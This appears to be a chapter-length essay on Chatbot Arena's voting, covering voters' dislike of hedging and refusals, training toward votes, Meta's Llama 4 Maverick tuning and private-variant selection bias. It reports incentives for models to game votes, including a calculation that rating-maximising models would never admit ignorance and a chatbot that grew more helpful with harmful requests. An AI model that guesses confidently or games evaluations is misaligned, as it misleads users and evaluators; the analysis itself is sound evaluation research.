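Answers that express doubt appear to win fewer votes. Fradkin and colleagues estimated their win rate at 47.5% after adjusting for differences in accuracy, which is equivalent to a loss of 17 points on Arena's scale. A model would lose that much only if it hedged in every battle and its rivals never did. The estimate doesn't distinguish justified doubt from needless caution.

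*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) suggested that people more readily believe a claim when a text states it assertively. Later evidence points more to a dislike of hedging than to a liking for emphasis. In the preference data that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined, annotators were biased against expressions of doubt, but they also chose plain statements 9% more often than statements with added expressions of certainty. If the same is true of Arena's voters, a model can gain votes by leaving out words like "probably", without adding words like "definitely".

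Reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers greatly reduced the bias by adjusting the reward models, which can't be done with voters. After the adjustment, the models favoured uncertain answers mainly when they would otherwise have ranked the answers wrongly.

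### Saying "I don't know"

Models lose far more votes by admitting ignorance than by hedging. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier to recognise refusals and applied it to nearly 50,000 Arena battles. The classifier separated refusals on ethical grounds from those where the model said it lacked the ability or information to answer.

| Type of answer | Wins, all battles | Wins against an ordinary answer |
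|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Lacks ability or information | 16% | 13% |
| Refuses on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Ties keep the figure for ordinary answers below one half. Voters were more forgiving when a refusal was detailed and addressed the question, or when the request was clearly unsafe.

The middle row is the closest to "I don't know", but it doesn't show that voters prefer a false answer to an honest admission, because the other model's answer may have been correct. Pasch's data don't record which ordinary answers were correct.

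Nahar and colleagues did know which answers were correct, and they also showed some participants refusals. A bare "I'm unable to answer that question" scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Refusals that gave a reason, such as conflicting information, scored 1.9 when they were rare and 1.4 when they were more frequent. False answers scored 3.0, even though participants recognised that they were less accurate than correct ones.

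This gives a model a reason to guess. If a guess has a probability $p$ of being correct, its expected satisfaction is

$$3.75\,p+3.0\,(1-p)=3.0+0.75\,p$$

This is more than 1.9 even when $p=0$, so a model maximising these ratings would never admit ignorance. False answers would have to score below about 1.1, close to the lowest possible rating, for a model with a 30% chance of being right to do better by admitting that it doesn't know. But these participants rated one answer at a time. In a battle, one model's "I don't know" might make the voter suspicious of the other's confident reply.

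After 18 questions, participants rated AI systems that sometimes refused to answer about as highly as one that never did. But the refusals did not make them trust those systems' other answers more. Gaining trust through candour is even harder on Arena, where voters do not know which model they are judging and so cannot consider its record.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, also estimated the causal effect of refusing risky requests, using cases where the same model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 cases he could measure precisely, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A model that refuses a risky request may know the answer, so this is stronger evidence of people's dislike of refusals than of how they respond to honesty. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which also concerns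 safety refusals, people reacted worst to a direct refusal and least badly to partial help. A model that doesn't know the tenant's local law might likewise lose fewer votes by explaining what it knows and where to find the rest.

### When votes follow accuracy

Voters reward accuracy when the difference is large enough to notice, as Fradkin and colleagues' data showed. Miroyan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. In 544 battles on the ordinary leaderboard, where the researchers hid the citations, voters had no clear overall preference, but they preferred the version with search on questions that asked for a fact. On the search leaderboard, a model without search lost to models with search by 90 votes to 126, and the gap was again widest on factual questions. Citations could not have influenced voters in the first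 comparison, but precise dates and figures might have. The version with search gave these more often, and they look convincing whether or not they are right.

Answers to factual questions are easier to check because a voter may know part of the answer or be able to look it up. But people don't necessarily check much even when they can. The students, for example, averaged only 2.4 tests per program.

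Expert voters should notice more than ordinary voters. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), people judging material in their own speciality deferred to a model's answer less often than people judging a neighbouring subject. They also had more specific expectations of how well sources should support a claim, and ordinary voters on the search leaderboard seem weakest at judging that support. Three experts rejudged 100 of that leaderboard's battles and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

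Experts often disagree too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a dataset of answer comparisons by crowd workers and experts, and found that two experts judging the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Switching between crowd and expert judgments had little effect on the order of models in a small leaderboard, because their scores were far apart. The same switch could easily change the order on Arena, where the gaps are much smaller.

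Using language models as judges would not solve the problem. The three tested in *Whose Gold?* agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such judges favoured vague and sycophantic answers more strongly than human annotators did.

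## Training models towards the vote

Voters' tastes are consistent enough that a developer can train a model to suit them. Developers already train chatbots on people's preferences, and Arena produces large numbers of questions, answers and preferences, so they can use the same methods to prepare a model for the leaderboard.

### From a question to a training run

If a model runs on its developer's own servers, Arena sends it the tenant's question through the developer's API, the connection that lets other software use the model. The developer therefore has the question before the tenant has read the answer. Her vote comes later and goes to Arena, so to learn how people vote, a developer needs the battles that Arena publishes or shares on request.

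With questions alone, a developer can do supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to questions like those on Arena. With votes, it can also build a reward model for RLHF. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the developer chooses the scores that best fit the votes under the formula

$$\Pr(y_A \text{ beats } y_B \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\right)}}$$

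This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with scores for answers instead of models. A reward model can score any answer, including one that nobody has voted on. The developer then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ is the average score of the model's answers. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model $\pi$ has moved from the original model $\pi_0$, and a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further to raise the score. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

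A developer can build a reward model without a special relationship with Arena. Fradkin and colleagues fitted their model of voters' choices entirely on public battles, and a developer could use a similar model to score its own answers. The main drawback of public data is its age, since the newest battles they used were from mid-2025.

After tuning the model, the developer can enter it on Arena to see whether it wins more often, then use the new battles in the next round of training.

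A model trained towards the vote can learn what people ask and which answers win. Learning what people ask makes it better at Arena's questions, which helps people with similar questions but may be of little use to others. Learning which answers win may make it more accurate, because accuracy has the largest effect on votes, but it may also teach the model to write at length and never admit ignorance. A reward model combines all of these in one score, so training can raise the score in whichever way is easiest.

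### Who receives the data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much of Arena's data each developer receives. They combined records of two million battles and examined 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. The paper discloses this, and researchers from several universities also took part, but Cohere stood to gain from some of the changes the paper recommends.

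"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates each developer's share of Chatbot Arena data from its models' share of the battles. By this estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. These shares overstate how much data each developer has that its rivals lack, because each battle sends the same question to two models.

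Arena disputed the paper's estimate of 8.8% for open models, saying it left out models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The paper now lists 29.7% for open-weight models and another 8.9% for fully open-source models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. But a large share for open models doesn't mean a large share for small developers, because Meta's models count as open.

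Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. Singh and colleagues define a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's battles in which it appears. For each developer they report the highest rate that any of its models reached on any day between January and March 2025:

| Developer | Highest daily sampling rate |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
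| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

These figures probably exaggerate the usual differences, because they are the highest daily rates from a sample of about 5,800 battles over three months. With only about 65 battles a day, daily rates are noisy, and the highest will tend to be well above average. Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users enjoy the site more that way. This is a reasonable aim, but it also gives developers of high-ranking models more data for training their next ones.

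Developers also differ in how much data they receive from each battle. A company that serves its model through its own API gets every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues found that if another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the battles involving its model. The shared battles include votes, so a developer that gets them may see far fewer prompts but still learn something about which responses win.

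A developer can collect more prompts by entering more variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three for the study, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Old prompts are useful partly because users repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month reduced the number of prompts by an average of 20%. Repetition from one month to the next matters more to a developer, because it has to train its model before the new votes come in. Of the prompts sent in December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and 9% appeared again in identical or nearly identical wording.

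Even this much repetition could affect the ranking. Suppose a developer has already trained on 9% of a month's questions, and its model wins 70% of those battles but only half of the others. The model would win 51.8% of battles overall and gain about 12 points, enough to move it up several places near the top. The 70% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often a model wins on questions it has seen before.

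A developer can also use prompts without training on them directly, for example to learn which languages to prepare for. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and the share in all languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% by January 2025. A developer that noticed this early could add more Russian to its training data and gain votes by serving Russian speakers better. In other ways, Arena's prompts are less typical of what people need. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena also does not accept prompts longer than 12,000 characters.

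### Training a small model on Arena data

To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, using the same number of training steps and changing only the mixture of data. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mixture. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, several languages, mathematics and code.

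The researchers tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English questions that Arena selected from its users' prompts. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Wins on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
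|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the best result, an increase from 23.5 to 49.9, as a relative gain of 112%. The same change in votes would add about 200 Arena points.

Arena objected that the experiment scored the models without human votes. Arena-Hard is a fixed list of questions with an AI judge, so Arena argued that the results are not reliable evidence of gains on the leaderboard itself. Arena is right that no human compared the three models, but how much this weakens the result depends on whether an AI judge and Arena's users reward the same things.

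Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure describes existing models and might not hold for models that a developer has tuned on Arena data. More recently, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten chatbots built from the same base model and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between a newer version of Arena-Hard and ratings from human votes. An AI judge can therefore put even closely related models in roughly the order that people would.

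The size of the gain is less certain, because AI judges seem to give more weight to style than people do. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) examined 10,000 conversations that experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo had all judged. It defined a trait's "strength" as how far choices agreed with the trait beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the two answers differed on it. On this scale, which runs from −1 to 1, structured formatting scored 0.22 to 0.23 among experts, 0.25 to 0.26 among non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4-Turbo. If Cohere's model learned a well-formatted style from the Arena data, GPT-4o may have rewarded it more than voters would.

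The gain from 23.5% to 49.9% is still large enough to be good evidence that Arena data can make a small model much better at answering Arena-style questions, at least as judged by an AI. It doesn't show how many leaderboard places a leading model would gain. Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because they did not search for the best data mixture or training settings. But a leading developer already has huge amounts of conversation data, so the same Arena data might add less.

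The experiment also doesn't show whether the model became familiar with the topics of Arena questions, the style of winning answers or both, because the Arena samples differed from Cohere's other data in both their questions and their answers. A developer could test this by training two models on the same Arena questions, one with the answers that won votes and the other with answers that experts chose for accuracy.

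Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model improved on Arena's questions but not in general. MMLU is a weak test of this because it uses multiple-choice questions to test factual knowledge, which practice at conversation is unlikely to teach. The model with 70% Arena data also scored higher than the one with 30%, so scores did not fall steadily as the share of Arena data rose. A better check would use open-ended questions from people outside Arena, such as a company's own customers.

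### Repeating the process with human voters

Huang and colleagues came closer to the full cycle, with real votes before and after training. Ten AI agents, each running a different leading model, independently trained the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model to be a chatbot. Visitors to a research conference and a website then compared the chatbots in blind battles. Each agent received 213 to 276 battles involving its own chatbot, including the votes, and had three more days to improve it. The researchers did not tell the agents what voters tended to favour. Nine of the ten agents used DPO or a similar method, judging by the names and code of their training jobs.

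The researchers held a second round of voting and compared each chatbot with NVIDIA's own version, the only model in both rounds. With style control, eight of the ten chatbots improved relative to NVIDIA's version, and the median gain was 28 points. On benchmarks, the median chatbot closed only two more percentage points of the gap between the untrained model and NVIDIA's version, and the chatbots that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks.

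The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained improved the most. In the first round it came last, with a median answer of only 61 tokens. After seeing the votes, the agent produced a chatbot with a median of 508 tokens, which cut the deficit to NVIDIA's version from 386 points to 81, or from 207 to 35 with style control. Style control therefore removes a little over 40% of the improvement. Some of what it removes may have been useful, since a fifth of the old answers were shorter than 150 characters and many users probably needed more.

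Chatbots could also gain points without giving longer answers. The one trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. GPT-6 Astra's chatbot stayed near the top after its median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points but also helped much more with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test of such help, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Voters' dislike of refusals might have contributed, but Huang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

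The votes may not account for all of these gains, because every agent also received extra training time and no comparison group received the time alone. The samples were also small. If the 795 votes behind the first round's ratings were spread evenly, each model appeared in about 145, which gives an interval of roughly ±57 points. All ten comparisons also used NVIDIA's version as the baseline, so a chance error in its score would shift them all in the same direction. These problems weaken the finding that eight out of ten improved.

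### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-documented case of a company tuning a model for Arena is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta publicly released the model's weights on 5 April 2025. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), an "experimental chat version" of the model had scored 1,417 on Arena. This put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The experimental version differed from the one people could download. Meta disclosed this in small print that described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", as TechCrunch first noticed and The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported. Many readers missed the disclosure. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it. The Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 4* called Meta's decision not to release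 that version "a major slight" to the people who build on its models.

Users soon reported that the downloaded model behaved quite differently from the one on Arena. A rumour also spread that Meta had trained its models on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied this and attributed the model's uneven quality to services that had not yet set it up properly. Meta did not deny tuning a model to please voters, which is a different practice from training on test questions.

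Arena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. Its statement, which Willison reproduced, said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customised to optimise for human preference. Arena also promised to update its rules and test the public version. A Meta spokesperson described the experimental version as one "that also performs well on LMArena" and said the company tries all kinds of variants. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules at the time.

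The published battles let researchers examine what Meta had changed. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version, then had a Google model judge which of the two answers showed more of each trait. A positive strength in the table means the Arena version showed more of that trait.

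| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| Verbose | 0.97 |
| Uses bold and italics | 0.96 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages with the user | 0.95 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty | −0.03 |
| Follows the requested format | −0.14 |
| Formal | −0.37 |

A strength of 0.97, close to the maximum, means the judge found the Arena version wordier in at least 97% of all pairs. The two versions barely differed in how readily they acknowledged uncertainty.

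These changes match what voters had rewarded before. In 10,000 Arena battles from mid-2024, Findeis and colleagues found that structured formatting and verbosity were the traits most strongly associated with winning (0.17 and 0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11). The match shows that Meta's changes suited voters, but not how Meta arrived at them. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reporter who read the published battles was baffled that voters kept choosing answers that seemed often wrong and far too long, though this was the reporter's impression and not based on a count of errors.

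By 12 April, Arena had collected enough votes to rank the public version, and The Decoder found it in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* pointed out that it was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the gaps between neighbouring models were small, so a difference of thirty places may sound larger than it was. On benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the public version 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time of release, although Arena's list contained different models.

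Style control, which adjusted for length and layout, lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth. Those features therefore seem to explain only part of its advantage over the public version. Enthusiasm and engagement could explain some of the rest, since the adjustment did not include them at the time. The experimental version may also have given better answers.

Meta's announcement describes how it trained Maverick in general, with a little supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on harder prompts, then a little DPO, but does not explain how the experimental version differed. So we can't tell whether Meta trained on Arena's votes, used a reward model built from other people's preferences, or simply asked for livelier answers. Meta had plenty of opportunity to learn from Arena, having tested 27 private variants there before the release.

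In an interview that Patel published as *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top of the leaderboard, and that the released model had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for leaderboards of this kind had "led us astray" and had not produced the best product, the most use or the best feedback inside Meta's own assistant.

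If Zuckerberg is right, Meta has seen firsthand that a model can do better in Arena's votes without better satisfying Meta's own users. But he gave no figures, and he was explaining why his company's model had ranked 35th. Meta's users may also want different things from Arena's voters. Zuckerberg argued that Arena's questions are often unlike what ordinary people ask in a product, so the failure he described could come from training on the wrong questions as much as from learning the wrong style.

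Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account to the Financial Times in January 2026. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He added that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. The quoted remarks are about Llama 4's benchmark results in general. They fit what happened on Arena but don't describe how Meta tuned the model.

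### How far other developers tune for votes

The evidence about other models is mostly indirect. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released a year before Maverick, scored about as well on Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both beat it on traditional benchmarks. *VibeCheck* (2024) found that in battles against those two models, Llama was funnier, used more formatting, gave more examples and commented less on ethics, all of which correlated with winning votes. Meta may have aimed for this style because of Arena, or because it wanted a friendly chatbot for its own apps, and the battle data are consistent with both explanations.

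The Decoder thought it likely that other developers optimise for Arena as Meta did, but offered no evidence. If every company trained towards the same votes, their models might grow more alike. Findeis and colleagues compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models released over about a year, using 500 prompts from Arena. The three families converged in how much they compliment the user. They still differed noticeably in their use of bold and italics, which voters tend to like and a developer could easily change. These companies therefore do not all seem to be following Arena's voters closely, at least on formatting.

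## Testing private versions and releasing the best

A developer can also test several variants privately and release the one with the highest score, without working out in advance what voters like. Arena shows the test results only to the developer, so the public doesn't see the lower scores.

The variant that comes first in such a test usually does so partly because voters like it better than the others and partly because it was lucky in the users and questions it drew. Only the advantage from voters liking it better lasts once new people vote. Arena and its critics disagree sharply about how much a developer gains by releasing the best variant, partly because Arena calculated the effect of luck while the critics mostly simulated differences in appeal.

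### Choosing among identical variants

Luck is easiest to study when the variants are all the same. Suppose a developer enters $N$ copies of a model whose true score is $\mu$. Arena's estimate for copy $k$ is $\mu+\varepsilon_k$, where the error $\varepsilon_k$ depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. Each estimate is correct on average. The highest one is too high on average, because a copy comes first by having the largest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

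$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k\,(\mu+\varepsilon_k)\right]=\mu+d_N\,\sigma$$

Here $d_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The standard error $\sigma$ is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes between evenly matched models, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes and 11 points at 1,000, the minimum Arena requires.

| Copies tested | Expected excess in standard errors | Points at 3,000 votes | Points at 1,000 votes |
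|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few copies. At 3,000 votes, going from 27 copies to 50 adds less than two points.

Singh and colleagues use $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ in place of $d_N$, a common approximation that is always somewhat too high. For 50 copies and 3,000 votes, it gives 17.7 points instead of 14.3. It still correctly shows that the gain grows very slowly with the number of copies and shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note responding to their calculation, gives the same pattern. Arena also ran a simulation starting from real battles and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties may explain why this is a little below 14, since a tie moves a score less than a win or a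 loss.

The two sides hardly disagree about identical variants. Arena calls the boost "minimal", which is fair as a description of how often users will notice a difference. But the word can understate the effect on rank, because a few points can move a model up several places near the top.

If Arena discards the test votes when a model is released and starts again, the extra points from luck disappear at once, on average. If it adds new votes to the old ones, the extra points fade gradually. A model that came first among 27 copies would still have about 8 of its 13 extra points after another 2,000 votes, and about one after another 27,000. Arena argues that the bias "quickly goes to zero" as fresh votes arrive, but its policy doesn't specify whether the final score includes the test votes. Much of the publicity also comes in the first days after a release, when the model has the fewest new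 votes.

### Choosing among variants that differ

In practice a developer tests variants that really do differ, for instance because it trained them on different data. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between variant $k$'s true score and the average of all the variants, and let these differences have a standard deviation of $\tau$. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and the best of $N$ exceeds the average by $d_N$ times that amount. Part of this excess is real and part is luck. With normal distributions they divide in proportion to their variances:

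$$\underbrace{d_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{survives fresh votes}}\;+\;\underbrace{d_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{vanishes}}$$

Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 6.3 and the developer tests 27 variants. The best one will score about 33 points above the average variant. About 28 of those points would remain however many new votes were collected, and about 5 come from luck and would disappear. Luck matters less than it did with identical copies because real differences mostly determine which variant comes first. The 15-point figure is only an illustration, but a gain of 28 points would cover most of the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

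A developer that tests private variants can therefore overtake one with better models, as Singh and colleagues simulated with two families of models. In an example using the formula, company B's variants are 20 points better than company A's on average. If A releases the best of 27 and B picks a variant without seeing any votes, A's model will end up about 8 points ahead, even after Arena has collected unlimited fresh votes. If B also tests 27 variants and releases the best, it regains its 20-point lead.

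Singh and colleagues call the surviving part of the gain a selection bias that never vanishes. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that some variants are better than others and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Arena has the stronger argument about the votes, because new voters would also prefer the chosen variant, so its score is not an error. But in its public reply, Arena also attributes any sizeable boost to "substantial model improvements", which votes alone can't establish. A variant may win because it is more accurate or because it has the other habits that voters reward. New votes don't help to tell which, since the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones.

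*Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that when candidates carry different biases, selecting the winner also selects for bias. If, for example, the spread of 15 points combined two independent parts, 9 points from differences in quality and 12 from differences in style (variances add, so $9^2+12^2=15^2$), about 10 of the 28 surviving points would come from quality and 18 from style. The released model would be better than the average variant, but its score would overstate the improvement almost threefold. If the variants that pleased voters most also tended to be less accurate, the gain in quality would be smaller and could become a loss.

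### Who was testing

Arena doesn't publish the names of the companies behind its code names, so Singh and colleagues asked the models. Between January and March 2025, their script started 5,864 battles, each with "Who are you?" or a similar question. It then asked something both models could answer equally well, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have affected the ranking.

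The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, all before the release of Llama 4, as well as ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard. Reka, a small company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers could not identify the makers of 14 other models.

The researchers acknowledge that this method can fail because a model can be wrong about who made it. The evidence is strong for a variant called "kronus", which named Meta in 73 replies. It is much weaker for seven variants called "unicorn-engine", which gave 18 such replies between them. They called themselves Llama, but other companies also build on Llama, as NVIDIA's private variants showed. Without those seven, Meta would still have had 20 private variants on the main leaderboard. Arena's reply did not dispute the researchers' figure for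 Meta. However, the period studied makes Meta look unusual because it covers the run-up to a major release, and other companies may test just as heavily before theirs.

The practice may also be older. A Google model took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues doubt that a company could retake first place so quickly unless it was testing several variants at once. But Google could also have had its next version nearly ready, so the timing is only suggestive.

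Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer can submit as many public and private variants as capacity allows, and that larger labs submit more because they develop more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But at least some of Cohere's tests were for the study itself, and Singh and colleagues report that the company had never tested privately on Arena before. They learned that other developers were testing several variants only after contacting Arena about something else.

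The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena points out that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But after the criticism, it promised to "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. This suggests that the earlier wording had not made the rule clear, which would have favoured companies that already knew about it.

### Two live experiments

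Singh and colleagues entered two pairs of Cohere models in March 2025 to see what developers could gain from private testing on Arena itself. The first pair were identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that can read images, and Arena did not know they were identical. The second pair were different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

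| Models entered | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, 8B | 1,052 (±21/22) | 1,069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Different variants, 32B | 1,059 (±18/23) | 1,097 (±29/25) | 9 |

Intervals this wide imply about 1,000 votes per copy in the first pair and a standard error of about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time, so chance could easily produce the result. Arena made this point in its reply, noting that the intervals overlap and complaining that the critics had left them out. The preprint now includes them.

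Arena's objection is correct, but it doesn't show that private testing is harmless. A developer that releases the better-scoring copy benefits from this ordinary variation. In this case, it would have gained four places with a model that was no better.

The 38-point gap in the second pair is harder to explain by chance, which would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Voters probably did prefer one variant. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of what the models obtained, so a typical gap may have been smaller. The true difference could also be well below 38 points, because the leading variant probably had some luck too.

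These experiments help assess the most disputed number in "The Leaderboard Illusion", the simulated gain from testing multiple variants. The May 2025 preprint gives two incompatible results for the same simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. The appendix repeats the smaller figure, so the researchers probably intended that one. The abstract of the version that Singh and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference gives no figure for the simulated gain.

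Arena objected that the result depends almost entirely on the spread the researchers assumed in the variants' scores, which it said they had chosen arbitrarily. The formula above also shows this dependence. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of about 26 points in their true scores, and a gain of 100 points from ten requires about 65. Counting sampling error, the two larger Aya models would have scored about 75 points apart on average with a spread of 65, and about 32 apart with a spread of 26. They actually scored 38 points apart, which is much closer to the second figure, but a single pair isn't enough to establish the spread.

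Neither side has measured how much a leading developer's variants differ in score. The developers know, because Arena sends them the scores, but Arena doesn't require them to publish those scores.

### Arena's rules today

Arena has rewritten its policy several times since the dispute. The current version still lets developers test multiple variants of an unreleased model, with no limit except the system's capacity. Each variant gets its own anonymous label and stays on the site until its score is stable or the developer withdraws it. Arena then sends the developer the result and conversation data to help improve the model. Private variants can appear in up to 80% of battles, because Arena reserves only 20% for pairs of public models.

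Once a model is public, the developer has less control. Arena will not pause or stop a test of a public model, and it publishes the score regardless of the result. If the votes date from before the release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new ones. In its first reply to critics, Arena planned to use this label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The current rule improves on that plan by covering every model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but it no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

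Arena can also list a model's score shortly before the general release if anyone can already chat with the model on Arena. The developer must publicly commit to a worldwide release within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days, as it must for publicly released models.

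These rules address the problem Llama 4 exposed, where the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. They do much less about selection, because a developer can still test 27 variants, release the winner unchanged and truthfully confirm that it is the model that was tested.

The policy has continued to change in smaller ways. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allowed a developer to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, for a public model. It also mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The current version omits both statements and now requires models to be available worldwide. Arena may not have ended these practices, and it still reserves the right to adjust how often models appear.

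### What became of the critics' recommendations

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has clearly adopted one:

| Recommendation | Position under Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, permanently | No: only the developer sees private results |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | No: capacity is the only limit |
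| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No: Arena can retire a model for reasons such as a newer version or cheaper, better rivals |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Not in this form: sampling is "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| List all the models that Arena has retired | Yes |

The recommendations about retired models came from a separate finding that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by March and April 2025, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Nearly two-thirds of the 205 were open-weight or open-source. Retirement can distort the ranking because a retired model's score rests on old questions and old opponents. In a simulation of 2,000 battles among seven models, Singh and colleagues recovered the correct order when every model met every other, but misplaced four models when some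 pairs never met.

Arena began a public list of retired models on 15 June 2025, according to an earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. In that version, Arena also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. In the current policy, it promises to share only "a fraction of the data" it collects, though this might still include all those votes.

The fourth recommendation is that Arena use a sampling method its founders had proposed, which favours the pairs of models for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. Uniform sampling treats models more equally than showing the leaders most often, but it uses many votes on pairs whose order is already clear.

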